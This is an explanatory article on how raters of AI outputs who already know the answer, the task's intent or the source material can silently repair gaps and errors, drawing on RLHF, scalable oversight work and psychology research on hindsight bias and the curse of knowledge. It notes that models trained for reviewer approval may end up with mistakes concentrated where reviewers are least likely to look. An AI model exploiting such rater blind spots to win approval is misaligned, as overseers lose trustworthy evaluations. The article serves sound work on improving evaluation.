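# Raters who know the answer: how prior knowledge hides flaws in AI outputs

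## What a rater knows and why it changes the rating

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn part of their behaviour from ratings, and developers also use ratings to evaluate finished models. A rater, who may be a person or another AI model, reads an output and decides whether it is correct, how it scores on a scale, or which of two outputs is better. Raters often know more about the task than the output conveys. They may have the correct answer, know what the person who set the task had in mind, or have read the document that the output summarises. This knowledge helps them catch false statements, but it can also lead them to fill in from memory what the output leaves out and approve an answer that would be useless to the person who asked.

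### How ratings train and test AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward learned from human ratings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and use these comparisons to train a reward model to predict which output a rater would prefer. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model towards higher scores.

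The most common kind of reward model gives each answer a single number, *r*. The difference between two numbers fixes the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by 2 has a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the choice, so the record is the same whether a rater preferred an answer because it was clear or because they already understood the subject.

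Lambert calls the learned reward at best a proxy for the real objective, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists labellers' biases among the things RLHF can amplify. The statistical overview *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that some newer methods train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. These methods still depend on the same human choices. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a model, and another stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as the result of a sum.

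In testing, raters usually work from a reference answer, the answer or solution that the task's makers consider correct. An AI judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' outputs, typically receives the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and returns a verdict. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes this as the standard protocol for question answering. Human raters often receive the same material. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), a study of reasoning failures, the human reviewers and the automated inspector both had the translated question, the numeric reference answer and the model's raw output.

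### Scalable oversight

Ratings are of little use if the rater cannot tell a good output from a bad one. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge reliably alone. The term's emphasis has shifted, as shown by the definitions collected in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). In 2016, Amodei and colleagues were concerned with making good use of limited human attention. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were concerned with systems that might outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires.

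*Confirmation bias* (2025) lists proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, and self-critique, in which a model points out flaws in its own work. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI developer using such protocols in production.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* why a reviewer's approval is not enough on hard tasks. They consider AI systems that carry out safety research, much of which has no clear criteria for success and is prone to systematic errors of human judgement. They argue that if AI systems are trained for approval on such work, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. What reviewers know partly determines which mistakes those are.

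### Three kinds of privileged information

Privileged information is anything the rater has that the output's intended reader or its author lacks. The definition includes the reader because an AI model may have information and still fail to pass it on. *Graders should cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for information that the grader has and the graded models do not. The paper takes the term from the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, who applied it to extra material that helps a learner, such as the reasoning behind a solution.

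The most familiar kind of prior knowledge is the reference answer. A rater who has a worked solution to a mathematics problem can compare the AI's output with it instead of solving the problem.

A rater may also know the task's intent, which is what its author meant to ask and wanted to see in a good response. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a cooking question whose guideline tells the grader to check that the response mentions adding a splash of cold water before cooking an omelette. A rater who has seen the guideline knows what the answer should contain, and may not notice if the question is ambiguous because they see only one reading of it.

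The remaining kind is the source material, such as the text, image or record the output is about. In *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a test of clinical nutrition advice in Indonesian, expert raters saw the patient's diagnosis and body measurements, while the AI judge saw only the reference answer and the candidate answer. The paper attributes part of the raters' disagreement with the AI judge over unsupported content to this difference in information rather than to a difference in reasoning.

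An informed rater has the privileged information in question, and an uninformed rater does not. The labels apply to one piece of information at a time, so a doctor who has read a patient's record but does not know the diagnosis is informed about the source and uninformed about the answer.

### Silent repair

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant how to reset a home router and is told "hold it until it flashes, then connect again". The router has a power button, a pairing button and a recessed reset button. It also has four lights, one of which flashes whenever data passes through. According to the manual, the owner should press the reset button with a pin until the power light flashes, then rejoin the Wi-Fi network with the password on the label.

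Three raters might respond as follows, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Rater | Comment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Has the manual | "Correct. You hold the reset button until the power light flashes and then rejoin the Wi-Fi. A little short." | 5 |
| Has only the router, like the user | "Hold which button? One of the lights is flashing already. And do I connect the cable or the Wi-Fi?" | 2 |
| Has the manual and checks the wording against it | "The procedure is right, but the answer names neither the button nor the light. A customer could easily hold the wrong one." | 2 |

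The first comment mentions a reset button and a power light, neither of which is in the assistant's answer. The rater took both from the manual and gave the assistant credit for them. This is silent repair, in which a rater uses their own knowledge to fill a gap or correct an error in an output without noticing it or marking the output down. The third rater has the same manual and understands the instruction just as well, but notices the gap and lowers the rating, so knowledge makes silent repair possible but not inevitable. The underlying difficulty is judging how things look to someone who lacks your information, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge.

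Whether the first rater's 5 is a mistake depends on what the score is for. It is weak evidence that the assistant knows the procedure, because a model that knew nothing about this router could have produced the same vague sentence. It is wrong as a prediction of whether the user will manage to reset the router, because a user who holds the pairing button and watches the data light has followed the instruction exactly without resetting anything.

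### Blinded to the answer and blinded to the origin

Researchers often describe their raters as "blinded", which can mean either that the raters don't know the correct answer (blinded to the answer) or that they don't know which system, person or treatment produced what they are rating (blinded to the origin). Blinding to the origin guards against prejudice for or against a source, but it does not prevent silent repair. A rater who has the router manual still knows the correct answer after the assistant's name is removed from the instruction.

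*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how expectations affect people's opinions of AI models, blinded its raters to the origin of the work. They did not know which model had produced each piece of work or how the researchers had presented that model to the participant, and they did not see the AI judge's scores. Raters blinded in this way may or may not know what a correct piece of work would look like.

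A medical study can blind raters to the source of an output while still showing them the correct answer. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) compared AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot from Google, with 20 primary care physicians over 149 simulated cases. Specialist physicians rated both AMIE and the physician on each case in a randomised, blinded sequence, but they could see the full case file, including the true diagnosis. They needed the diagnosis to decide whether a list of possible diseases contained the right one. They also rated how well each side had questioned the patient, and the benefit of knowing the diagnosis is less obvious there. A vague question can seem shrewd to someone who already knows which disease the patient has. The study had no comparison group of specialists without the diagnosis, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

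A later trial of AMIE with real patients in a Boston clinic separated these jobs. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, asked physicians to rate AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans against those of the clinic's staff. To hide the origin, the researchers cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length and put the plans into a common format. The blinding only partly worked. The raters guessed the origin in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of their guesses.

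Accuracy was scored separately. Eight weeks after each visit, a panel of three physicians used the patient's medical records to decide the final diagnosis. They did this without seeing AMIE's output, so its suggestions could not influence the reference answer. Two of the three then scored AMIE's lists against that diagnosis, knowing both the answer and that the lists came from AMIE.

The reverse arrangement is common outside research. When people compare two named chatbots on a question they cannot answer themselves, they know which chatbot wrote each response but don't know the correct answer.

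### False acceptance and false rejection

A rater can err by passing a flawed output (false acceptance) or by failing a sound one (false rejection). Papers on automatic grading, such as *SLMJury* (2026), usually call these errors false positives and false negatives.

The manual led the first rater to give the router instruction a 5, which was a false acceptance. But suppose the assistant had instead written, "Hold the pairing button for ten seconds until the power light flashes, then rejoin the Wi-Fi network." This instruction is specific and easy to follow, but it is wrong. The rater without the manual has no reason to object and may well give it a 5, while either rater with the manual would probably catch the error at once.

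The second danger appeared in the experiments behind *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), where evaluators sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, the same features that let errors pass. They were also more satisfied with answers that had more references, even when the answers' credibility was doubtful. Giving raters more information can help. Zhou and colleagues found that individual people agreed better with the average vote of five human graders when they had privileged information, and that AI judges' agreement improved even more. But agreement with other graders is an incomplete test, because a group of people can all overlook the same gap.

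Knowledge therefore makes raters less likely to accept a flawed answer because they believe a false claim, but more likely to accept one because they understand it better than its reader could. Which effect is larger should depend on the flaws in the outputs. The rater with the manual is the better choice if most of them are confident errors, but the rater without it will notice more of them if most are omissions and ambiguities.

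Existing comparisons often cannot separate the two. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested AI models on questions about Korean statutes, and two of its authors checked an AI judge's grading with the official answer and the relevant legal documents in hand. The judge also graded against the official answer. It rejected 10.8% of all answers that the people accepted, and accepted only 0.9% that the people rejected. The paper concludes that the judge is stricter than human raters, for example on answers that are factually consistent but underspecified. But an informed person can fill in what an underspecified answer leaves out without noticing. Without ratings from someone who lacked the official answer, we cannot tell whether the judge was too harsh or the people were too generous.

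### When informed raters are too severe

Knowing the reference answer can also lower ratings. Suppose the router's owner can reset it from a settings page in a web browser, but the manual doesn't mention this. If an assistant explains this method, its answer is sound, but a rater who checks it against the manual may fail it.

Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, looked for this effect in people. Twenty annotators scored how much of the meaning was preserved in the same 100 machine translations from Chinese. They were split into four groups of five, and each group had a different professional translation as its reference. The groups' average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74 out of 5. The machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you" averaged 3.4 in the group whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control",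 and between 2.0 and 2.8 in the groups whose references expressed the same idea in other words.

Some of the spread between groups could arise because the five people in one group were stricter than the five in another. To allow for this, the researchers compared pairs of annotators and found that those who shared a reference agreed slightly more than those who did not, at 0.37 against 0.33 on a weighted scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They had also picked sentences whose similarity to the four references varied widely, which made an effect easier to find.

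A year later, Ma, Graham and colleagues investigated the bias again with quality-controlled crowd workers and found no significant evidence of it (*Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, 2017). How strongly a reference affects human scores of translations is therefore still disputed.

It is clearer that references can be incomplete or mistaken. While developing *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what AI models know about early literacy, its makers noticed that many models kept giving the same valid synonym, which was missing from the list of accepted answers. In *IndoNutriQA*, expert raters identified the reference as wrong in their notes on 5 of the 50 answers they audited. A rater who trusts a mistaken reference may fail a correct answer and pass one that repeats the mistake.

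## Hindsight bias and the curse of knowledge

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied the problem that the rater with the router manual faces. In most of their experiments, people who know an answer overestimate how obvious it is to those who don't, even when they are asked to ignore what they know.

Hindsight bias and outcome bias are closely related to the curse of knowledge. In hindsight bias, people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. In outcome bias, they judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

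### Fischhoff's experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about. One described a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the account and estimated the probability of each of four possible endings. Four other groups estimated the same probabilities, but their accounts included a sentence on how the war had ended. Each of these groups read a different ending.

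| Ending | Average estimate from readers who knew no ending | Average estimate from readers who had this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The rise for a British victory was the largest in the study. Across four events and several groups of students, telling students how a story ended raised the probability they gave that ending in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Three of the four endings to each story were false, but students who were told them found them predictable too. By the same logic, a mistaken reference answer could look as obvious to a rater as a correct one.

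The ending also changed how relevant readers found the evidence. One detail in the account is that British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. Readers who believed that the British had won rated its relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 for readers who believed that the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 for those who knew no ending.

These shifts are not necessarily errors. Someone who hears that the Gurkhas won may reasonably conclude that mountain warfare favoured them more than the account suggested. Fischhoff therefore ran two more experiments in which the right response was to ignore the ending. In one, 80 students answered as they would have done if they had not known what happened. Their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of readers who really didn't know, which is statistically indistinguishable from the original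 10.8. In the other, 94 students predicted the answers of fellow students who did not know the ending. Those who knew it themselves predicted figures 8.7 points higher than those who made the same prediction without knowing. (Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, adapts this test to AI models, with and without an instruction to set the outcome aside.)

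### Measuring the curse of knowledge

Elizabeth Newton showed a more extreme case in her 1990 doctoral dissertation at Stanford. Some participants tapped out the rhythm of a well-known song, such as "Happy Birthday to You", and others tried to name it. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about 50% of the songs, but the listeners recognised about 3%. Tappers hear the melody and words in their heads as they tap, while listeners hear only knocks. The rater who read "hold it" and thought of the reset button was in a similar position to the tappers.

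Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, expressed the effect as a formula. When an informed person predicts what a less informed person thinks, the prediction is a mixture of the other person's actual estimate and their own:

$$\text{attributed estimate} = (1-\omega)\times\text{their true estimate} + \omega\times\text{own estimate}$$

The weight ω (omega) measures the bias. At 0, the informed person predicts the other person's view correctly, and at 1, the informed person assumes the other shares all their knowledge. Suppose someone who has read only a question thinks a proposed answer has a 10% chance of being correct, while someone who has seen the solution thinks it has a 90% chance. If ω is 0.3, the informed person will expect the other to estimate 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 34%.

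The formula can also be solved for ω by dividing the error in the prediction (34 − 10) by the gap between the two people's own views (90 − 10), which gives 0.3 again. If Newton's tappers were certain of the tune themselves, their ω was about (50 − 3) / (100 − 3), or 0.48. In Fischhoff's last experiment, the true estimates for the four endings averaged about 25%, so a rise of 8.7 points towards 100% implies an ω of only 0.12. These calculations are rough, but they suggest that the bias depends heavily on the task and that no single correction would suit every kind of rating.

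Economists had usually assumed that ω was 0, because a trader who knows more than a rival can in principle ignore the extra information. Camerer and colleagues tested this assumption by having students trade for money. First, 51 business students read reports on eight real companies and predicted each one's earnings per share for 1980. Two months later, two groups of nine students received the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings added. For each company, they traded an asset that paid the 51 students' average prediction, so anyone who relied on the actual earnings would misprice it.

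Prices settled between the first group's prediction and the actual earnings. Another 32 students, who knew the actual earnings, guessed the first group's average prediction on their own and earned a dollar for each close guess. Thirteen of them were told the correct average after every guess, but this feedback did not reduce their bias. Trading reduced the bias by about half, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The less biased traders tended to know that they were less biased, and they made slightly more than their share of bids, offers and trades.

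As a check, other groups of students guessed the first group's predictions without seeing the actual earnings, and their guesses showed no consistent bias. The bias among people who had seen the earnings therefore came from the extra information, not from the difficulty of predicting strangers' opinions. Most people who rate AI outputs have no market to correct this bias.

### Why people cannot set an answer aside

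One of the companies in the trading experiment, Diamond Shamrock, earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. Its report mentioned that an acquisition had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would probably matter less in 1980. This remark seems to make the 1980 result predictable to someone who already knows it, because $3.37 plus 30 cents is $3.67, but other readers would see it as just one of many remarks in the report.

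Psychologists disagree about what happens in the informed reader's mind. The simplest account is anchoring, in which people start from their own view and do not adjust far enough towards the other person's. Fischhoff suggested that people might start with a probability of 100% for an ending they know to be true and then look for reasons to lower it. The ω formula describes the result of such a process, but other processes could produce the same mixture. The bias in the earnings experiment persisted even when people were paid for accuracy, which suggests that lack of effort is not the only cause.

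Another explanation is that people find what they already know easy to take in, and mistake that ease for a sign that it is common knowledge. In a study by Birch, Brosseau-Liard and colleagues (2017), students who had seen a set of factual questions on an earlier day, without the answers, estimated that more of their peers would know the answers than did students who were new to the questions. Nobody had given them an answer to anchor on, so familiarity alone must have raised their estimates. The same ease may help explain why readers miss mistakes in a text whose meaning they already know.

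Learning the outcome may also change the memory itself. On this view, people combine what they have learned with everything else they know about the subject, and this replaces their earlier state of mind. The shifting relevance scores in the Gurkha experiment fit this account. So does a study by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, in which students estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, then tried to recall their estimates weeks or months later. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events that they believed had happened.

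More recent evidence separates this rebuilding from simple anchoring. Groß, Kreis and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Updating in Real-World Estimation*, found that people can show hindsight bias about an item after learning the true figures only for other items of the same kind. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (2025), a follow-up, notes that this bias appeared alongside better estimates for new items, as would be expected if both come from learning. In a related experiment on the populations of countries, people who saw the same numbers in a form they could not learn from showed no hindsight bias, although the numbers could still have served as anchors.

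Anchoring and ease of processing may still play a role in other tasks, and all of these effects may have influenced Newton's tappers at once. But rebuilding best explains why an instruction to ignore the answer fails. A rater can sincerely try to ignore the answer and still find the router instruction clear, because knowing about the reset button has changed what the word "it" seems to mean.

### How large and how reliable the effect is

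*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If estimates follow a bell curve, someone who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than someone who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The bias is consistent across groups, but many individual judgements are unaffected.

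Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment, in which students tried to ignore the ending, have given conflicting results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen et al., 2021) replicated it with 890 participants, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda et al., 2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the ending and those who did not. An unplanned analysis pooling all the comparisons in the Brazilian study found an effect of 0.12.

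FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 study and two failures. The second failure, Pinto (2024), probably describes the same sample as Seda and colleagues, since their summaries are almost identical. The record is therefore closer to one success and one failure, and the larger study found the effect. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* adds a successful replication by Chen and colleagues of another early experiment, from 1977, with an effect of 0.40 in 608 people. Given the hundreds of earlier results, the Brazilian study is better evidence that the effect varies between materials and populations than that it does not exist.

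Estimates of the curse of knowledge have shrunk more clearly in one well-known task. Birch and Bloom (2007) told students at Yale a story in which a girl called Vicki leaves her violin in one place and her sister Denise moves it while she is away. Students who knew where Denise had put the violin thought it more likely that Vicki would look there first, although Vicki could not have known. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven experiments with large samples, could not reproduce the finding reliably, and estimated that the true effect was less than half the size Birch and Bloom had reported.

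The violin story may be an easy case, because the reader has only one fact to discount and knows which one it is. A worked solution is harder to discount, since it affects how a rater understands every line of an answer. That would fit the larger effects in some of the other experiments, but nobody has compared the tasks directly.

### Radiologists and earlier scans

Experts face this problem too. When a patient develops cancer, doctors or lawyers may check an earlier scan to see whether the radiologist missed it. Muhm and colleagues (1983) did this on a larger scale at the Mayo Clinic, where a screening programme had X-rayed the chests of heavy smokers every four months. With the later films available, they could see on earlier films about 90% of the cancers in the outer parts of the lungs.

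The second look may be accurate. The shadow is there, and a radiologist who knows where the tumour grew can examine one small area closely instead of searching the whole chest. But this does not mean that a competent radiologist should have reported it the first time. The 90% figure includes both careless misses and shadows that stand out only to someone who knows where to look, and repeating the informed reading would not show which are which. A fairer test would mix the old films with normal ones and show them to radiologists who do not know which patients became ill.

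In *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, Wu, Shimojo and colleagues studied the same difficulty in a simpler task. Some participants decided whether blurred photographs contained people. Others, who saw the photographs in focus, estimated how many of the first group had judged each one correctly. Knowing what was in the picture distorted their estimates much as knowing how a historical event ended distorts judgments about it.

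### When an outcome is evidence about a decision

Hindsight bias affects how likely an event seems. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether outcomes also affect ratings of a decision when everyone agrees on the odds. Twenty students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and extends life but kills 8% of patients. The decision scored 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

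One objection is that people are often right to learn from results. Suppose half of surgeons are careful and lose 5% of their patients, while the other half are careless and lose 20%. If all you know is that a patient died, the chance that the surgeon was careless rises from 50% to 80%. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is legitimate evidence when it reveals something the decision-maker knew or did that the judge could not observe. It becomes a source of bias when the judge already has all the relevant information.

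They tried to create that second situation with gambles. In one case a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and participants could assume that a fair roulette wheel decided the result. Participants rated his choice to gamble 7.5 on a scale from −30 to 30 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The result of the spin isn't evidence about his reasoning, so the 14-point difference is hard to defend. The result affected ratings even when he turned the gamble down. Taking the safe $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

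The researchers suspected that a bad outcome draws attention to the arguments against a decision. They asked participants to rate how important each argument was, and found the expected pattern for physicians' decisions to operate but not for patients' decisions or for medical tests. This shift in attention could therefore explain only part of the bias.

In the first experiment, the last eight participants also said whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still favoured successful decisions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The effect was 0.64 standard deviations among the 44 people who said outcomes should not count, though the estimate is imprecise with so few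 people.

Most of the others thought that outcomes *should* count. The average answer to that question was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). This makes the larger study harder to interpret, because many participants were applying a standard they endorsed, or at least were willing to defend after giving their rating. Telling people to be unbiased would do little if they think a good result is part of what makes a decision good.

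The same distinction applies to AI outputs. A correct final answer is reasonable evidence about a model's reasoning when that reasoning is hidden, but it does not fill a gap in reasoning that the rater can see. However, a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is stronger evidence of a mistake than a patient's death is when judging a surgeon. A sound decision to operate can end badly by chance, whereas a wrong mathematical result means that there is a mistake somewhere in the solution or its starting assumptions.

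### Attempts to remove the bias

Telling people to ignore an answer does so little that researchers have tried other remedies. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might work. We would expect warnings to fail if learning the answer has already changed how the evidence looks, because people who know about the bias still cannot tell which of their impressions came from the answer.

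Asking people to consider alternatives has worked better. Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988) gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some learned which diagnosis was correct and then estimated the probability they would have assigned to it beforehand. Hindsight bias was less common among those who first had to write down one reason why each diagnosis might be right. The exercise makes people reconsider evidence they tend to overlook once they know the correct diagnosis.

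Listing more alternatives can increase hindsight bias. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) asked people to list either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten struggled, and they showed more hindsight bias than those asked for two. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome had been inevitable, which also supports the idea that people confuse ease with obviousness. A rater who has to list every possible misreading of an AI's answer could also struggle, and conclude that the answer must be clear.

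A different approach is to show informed people what uninformed people do. In the experiment with blurred photographs, Wu and colleagues recorded where the first group looked while trying to make out the pictures. When they showed these eye movements to participants who knew what was in the photographs, the participants' hindsight bias shrank. They could see where someone without the answer had searched, so they didn't have to rely on imagination alone.

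## How readers and listeners repair flawed language

In most of the hindsight experiments, people made a considered judgement when they already knew the answer. Prior knowledge can also affect raters earlier, while they are still reading. People use their expectations to make sense of a text, which is why they can usually follow a message with a typing error or a missing word. In the same way, raters can mentally correct a flaw without noticing it, before they begin to think about a score.

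### Proofreading familiar text

Writers often miss mistakes in their own work, supposedly because they know what they meant to write. *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading* (Daneman and Stainton, 1993) tested this with students who spent 30 minutes writing an essay on student life. Twenty minutes later, the students looked for errors in their own essay, in an unfamiliar essay by someone else, or in someone else's essay after reading an error-free copy of it. One error was "The best part of student like is socializing", where "like" should be "life". Students found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar ones. After a second experiment with a two-week gap, Daneman and Stainton attributed this to extreme familiarity with the text rather than to having written it.

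But students who had read the error-free copy found more errors than students who had not seen the essay before. Of the three situations, theirs is the closest to having a reference answer.

Later studies disagree on whether familiarity with a text helps people find its errors. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* (Harris and Perfetti, 2016) describes two studies in which reading a passage beforehand made proofreading faster and more accurate, and one in which it made people miss more errors. In other work it describes, typing out a passage helped people notice misspellings in it, but composing their own essay from the same information did not. Perhaps remembering the exact words makes any departure from them stand out, while remembering the meaning lets readers fill in whatever the text lacks. If so, a rater who relies on memory of a reference answer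 is more likely to repair an output's flaws without noticing than one who compares the two texts line by line.

Expectations can hide errors even in a text the reader has never seen. Harris and Perfetti analysed the work of 71 students who proofread a 14-page biography of Al Gore containing 40 misspellings, ten repeated words and ten missing words. Some students saw a misspelled word in a context that made it easy to predict, as in "solar sistem", while others saw the same word in a context that did not, as in "cosmos sistem". The students caught about 80% of the misspellings in predictable words and 86% in unpredictable ones.

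Missing words were much harder to spot. Students who were told to look for them found only 52%. A different group, told to put finding errors ahead of understanding the text, found 57%. In a group who thought the study was about reading comprehension, those who marked any errors found 34%. These figures are consistent with silent repair, because a reader has to supply a missing word to understand the sentence. But some of the misses probably happened because readers skim over short words. The first group also found only 48% of the repeated words, where there was nothing to supply.

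### The Moses illusion

Most people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", even though most of them know that Noah built the Ark in the Bible. Erickson and Mattson first studied this illusion in 1981, when they asked people four such questions after warning them that some might be flawed. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that people gave the expected answer 52.3% of the time, even though they knew enough to spot the error. The rate fell to 26.5% when Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements that began with the wrong name and asked whether each was true or false.

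Reder and Kusbit's results suggest that many readers never notice the wrong name, rather than noticing it and politely answering the question they think the researcher meant. Some people in the study had to take each question literally and answer "can't say" if it contained a mistake. Others had to ignore small mistakes and answer the intended question. If readers normally notice the mistake and then overlook it, ignoring mistakes should be harder because it takes an extra step. But people found it easier: they made fewer errors and responded faster.

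Speckmann and Unkelbach objected that this argument assumes people remember and follow their instructions. They therefore added "can't say" to the possible answers for every question, so that people could object without breaking the rules of polite conversation. Their 98 students answered 40 questions, half of which contained a wrong detail. The students gave the expected answer to 49% of the flawed questions and chose "can't say" for 39%. They also chose "can't say" for 11% of the sound questions, so the option produced some false rejections.

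The 49% overstates how often people failed to use what they knew. In a separate test, 120 students from the same population could supply the correct detail only about 70% of the time, so some of those who missed a mistake probably didn't know the fact. In later experiments the researchers paid people for correct answers and charged them for wrong ones. This reduced the illusion only slightly, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of it.

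The Moses illusion works only when the wrong detail is close to the right one. Moses and Noah are both figures from the Old Testament, and the illusion disappeared when Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon. A common explanation is that readers check a sentence only roughly against memory and accept it if enough of it matches. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025), however, argues that readers' responses depend on both incorrect and correct intuitions, so they can sometimes notice the mistake without slow, careful thought.

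Expertise helps people notice errors, but they still miss some. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, asked graduate students in biology and history to watch for errors in questions such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching for gold.) The students caught more errors in their own subject than in the other, but missed some even when the researchers bolded and underlined them.

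These experiments show that a rater can know the fact that exposes an error, read the error, and not connect the two. The risk is greatest when the error is close to the right answer, such as the name of a related drug or the wrong one of two similar theorems. The experiments do not show that informed raters do worse than uninformed ones, since someone who has never heard of the Ark would have no reason to object to Moses.

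### Hearing expected words

Listeners repair speech in much the same way. Sohoglu, Peelle and colleagues (2012) played listeners single spoken words with much of the acoustic detail removed, which made them sound like a harsh whisper. Just before each recording, listeners saw the same word in writing, a different word, or a neutral string of characters. They rated the speech as clearer when the text matched, even though the sound was the same.

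In 2014, the same group tested whether knowing the word changes what listeners hear or only how they rate it afterwards. If listeners were only revising their ratings, text shown just after the sound should have about the same effect as text shown just before it. Text shown before the sound had a larger effect, and the effect declined when the text appeared more than 120 milliseconds after the speech began, which is too soon for a deliberate judgement. The researchers concluded that knowing the word changes how the brain processes the sound itself.

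The phonetician Helen Fraser has studied what this means for criminal trials, where jurors may read a police transcript while listening to an unclear covert recording. In one Australian murder case, the transcript included the phrase "at the start we made a pact". Fraser and Stevenson (2014) played the recording to people who had not seen the transcript. They did not hear the phrase at first, but many did once the researchers suggested it. Fraser analysed the recording herself and concluded that the transcript was wrong. People can hear words that were never spoken, just as Fischhoff's students found false endings to the Gurkha war predictable.

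Ratings of how intelligible someone's speech is have the same problem. Beukelman and Yorkston (1980) studied speakers with dysarthria, a disorder that weakens control of the muscles used in speech, and found that listeners who knew the passage gave higher estimates of intelligibility. A speech therapist who has heard the same test passage many times is therefore a poor judge of whether a stranger would understand a patient reading it, even if the therapist can hear which sounds are wrong.

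### What raters of translations see

Raters of machine translation have different knowledge depending on whether they see the source text, a reference translation (usually by a professional), or neither. Researchers also distinguish adequacy, which is how much of the source's meaning a translation preserves, from fluency, which is how natural it sounds.

| Shown with the translation | What the rater can catch | What the rater may get wrong |
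|---|---|---|
| Source text | Meaning that the system lost, added or changed | May pass an obscure sentence because the source makes its meaning obvious |
| Reference translation | Differences in meaning from the reference | May trust a mistake in the reference, mark down sound wording that differs from it, or pass an obscure sentence |
| Neither | Nonsense, bad grammar and inconsistency | May pass a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning |

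Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal argue in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) that nobody can properly judge adequacy without the source. Their example is the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", in which "his" could refer to either man. A professional translator might choose Mohan, perhaps because the ambiguity is awkward to keep in the target language. A rater who sees only that reference translation may then mark down a translation that keeps the ambiguity, although it is more faithful to the source.

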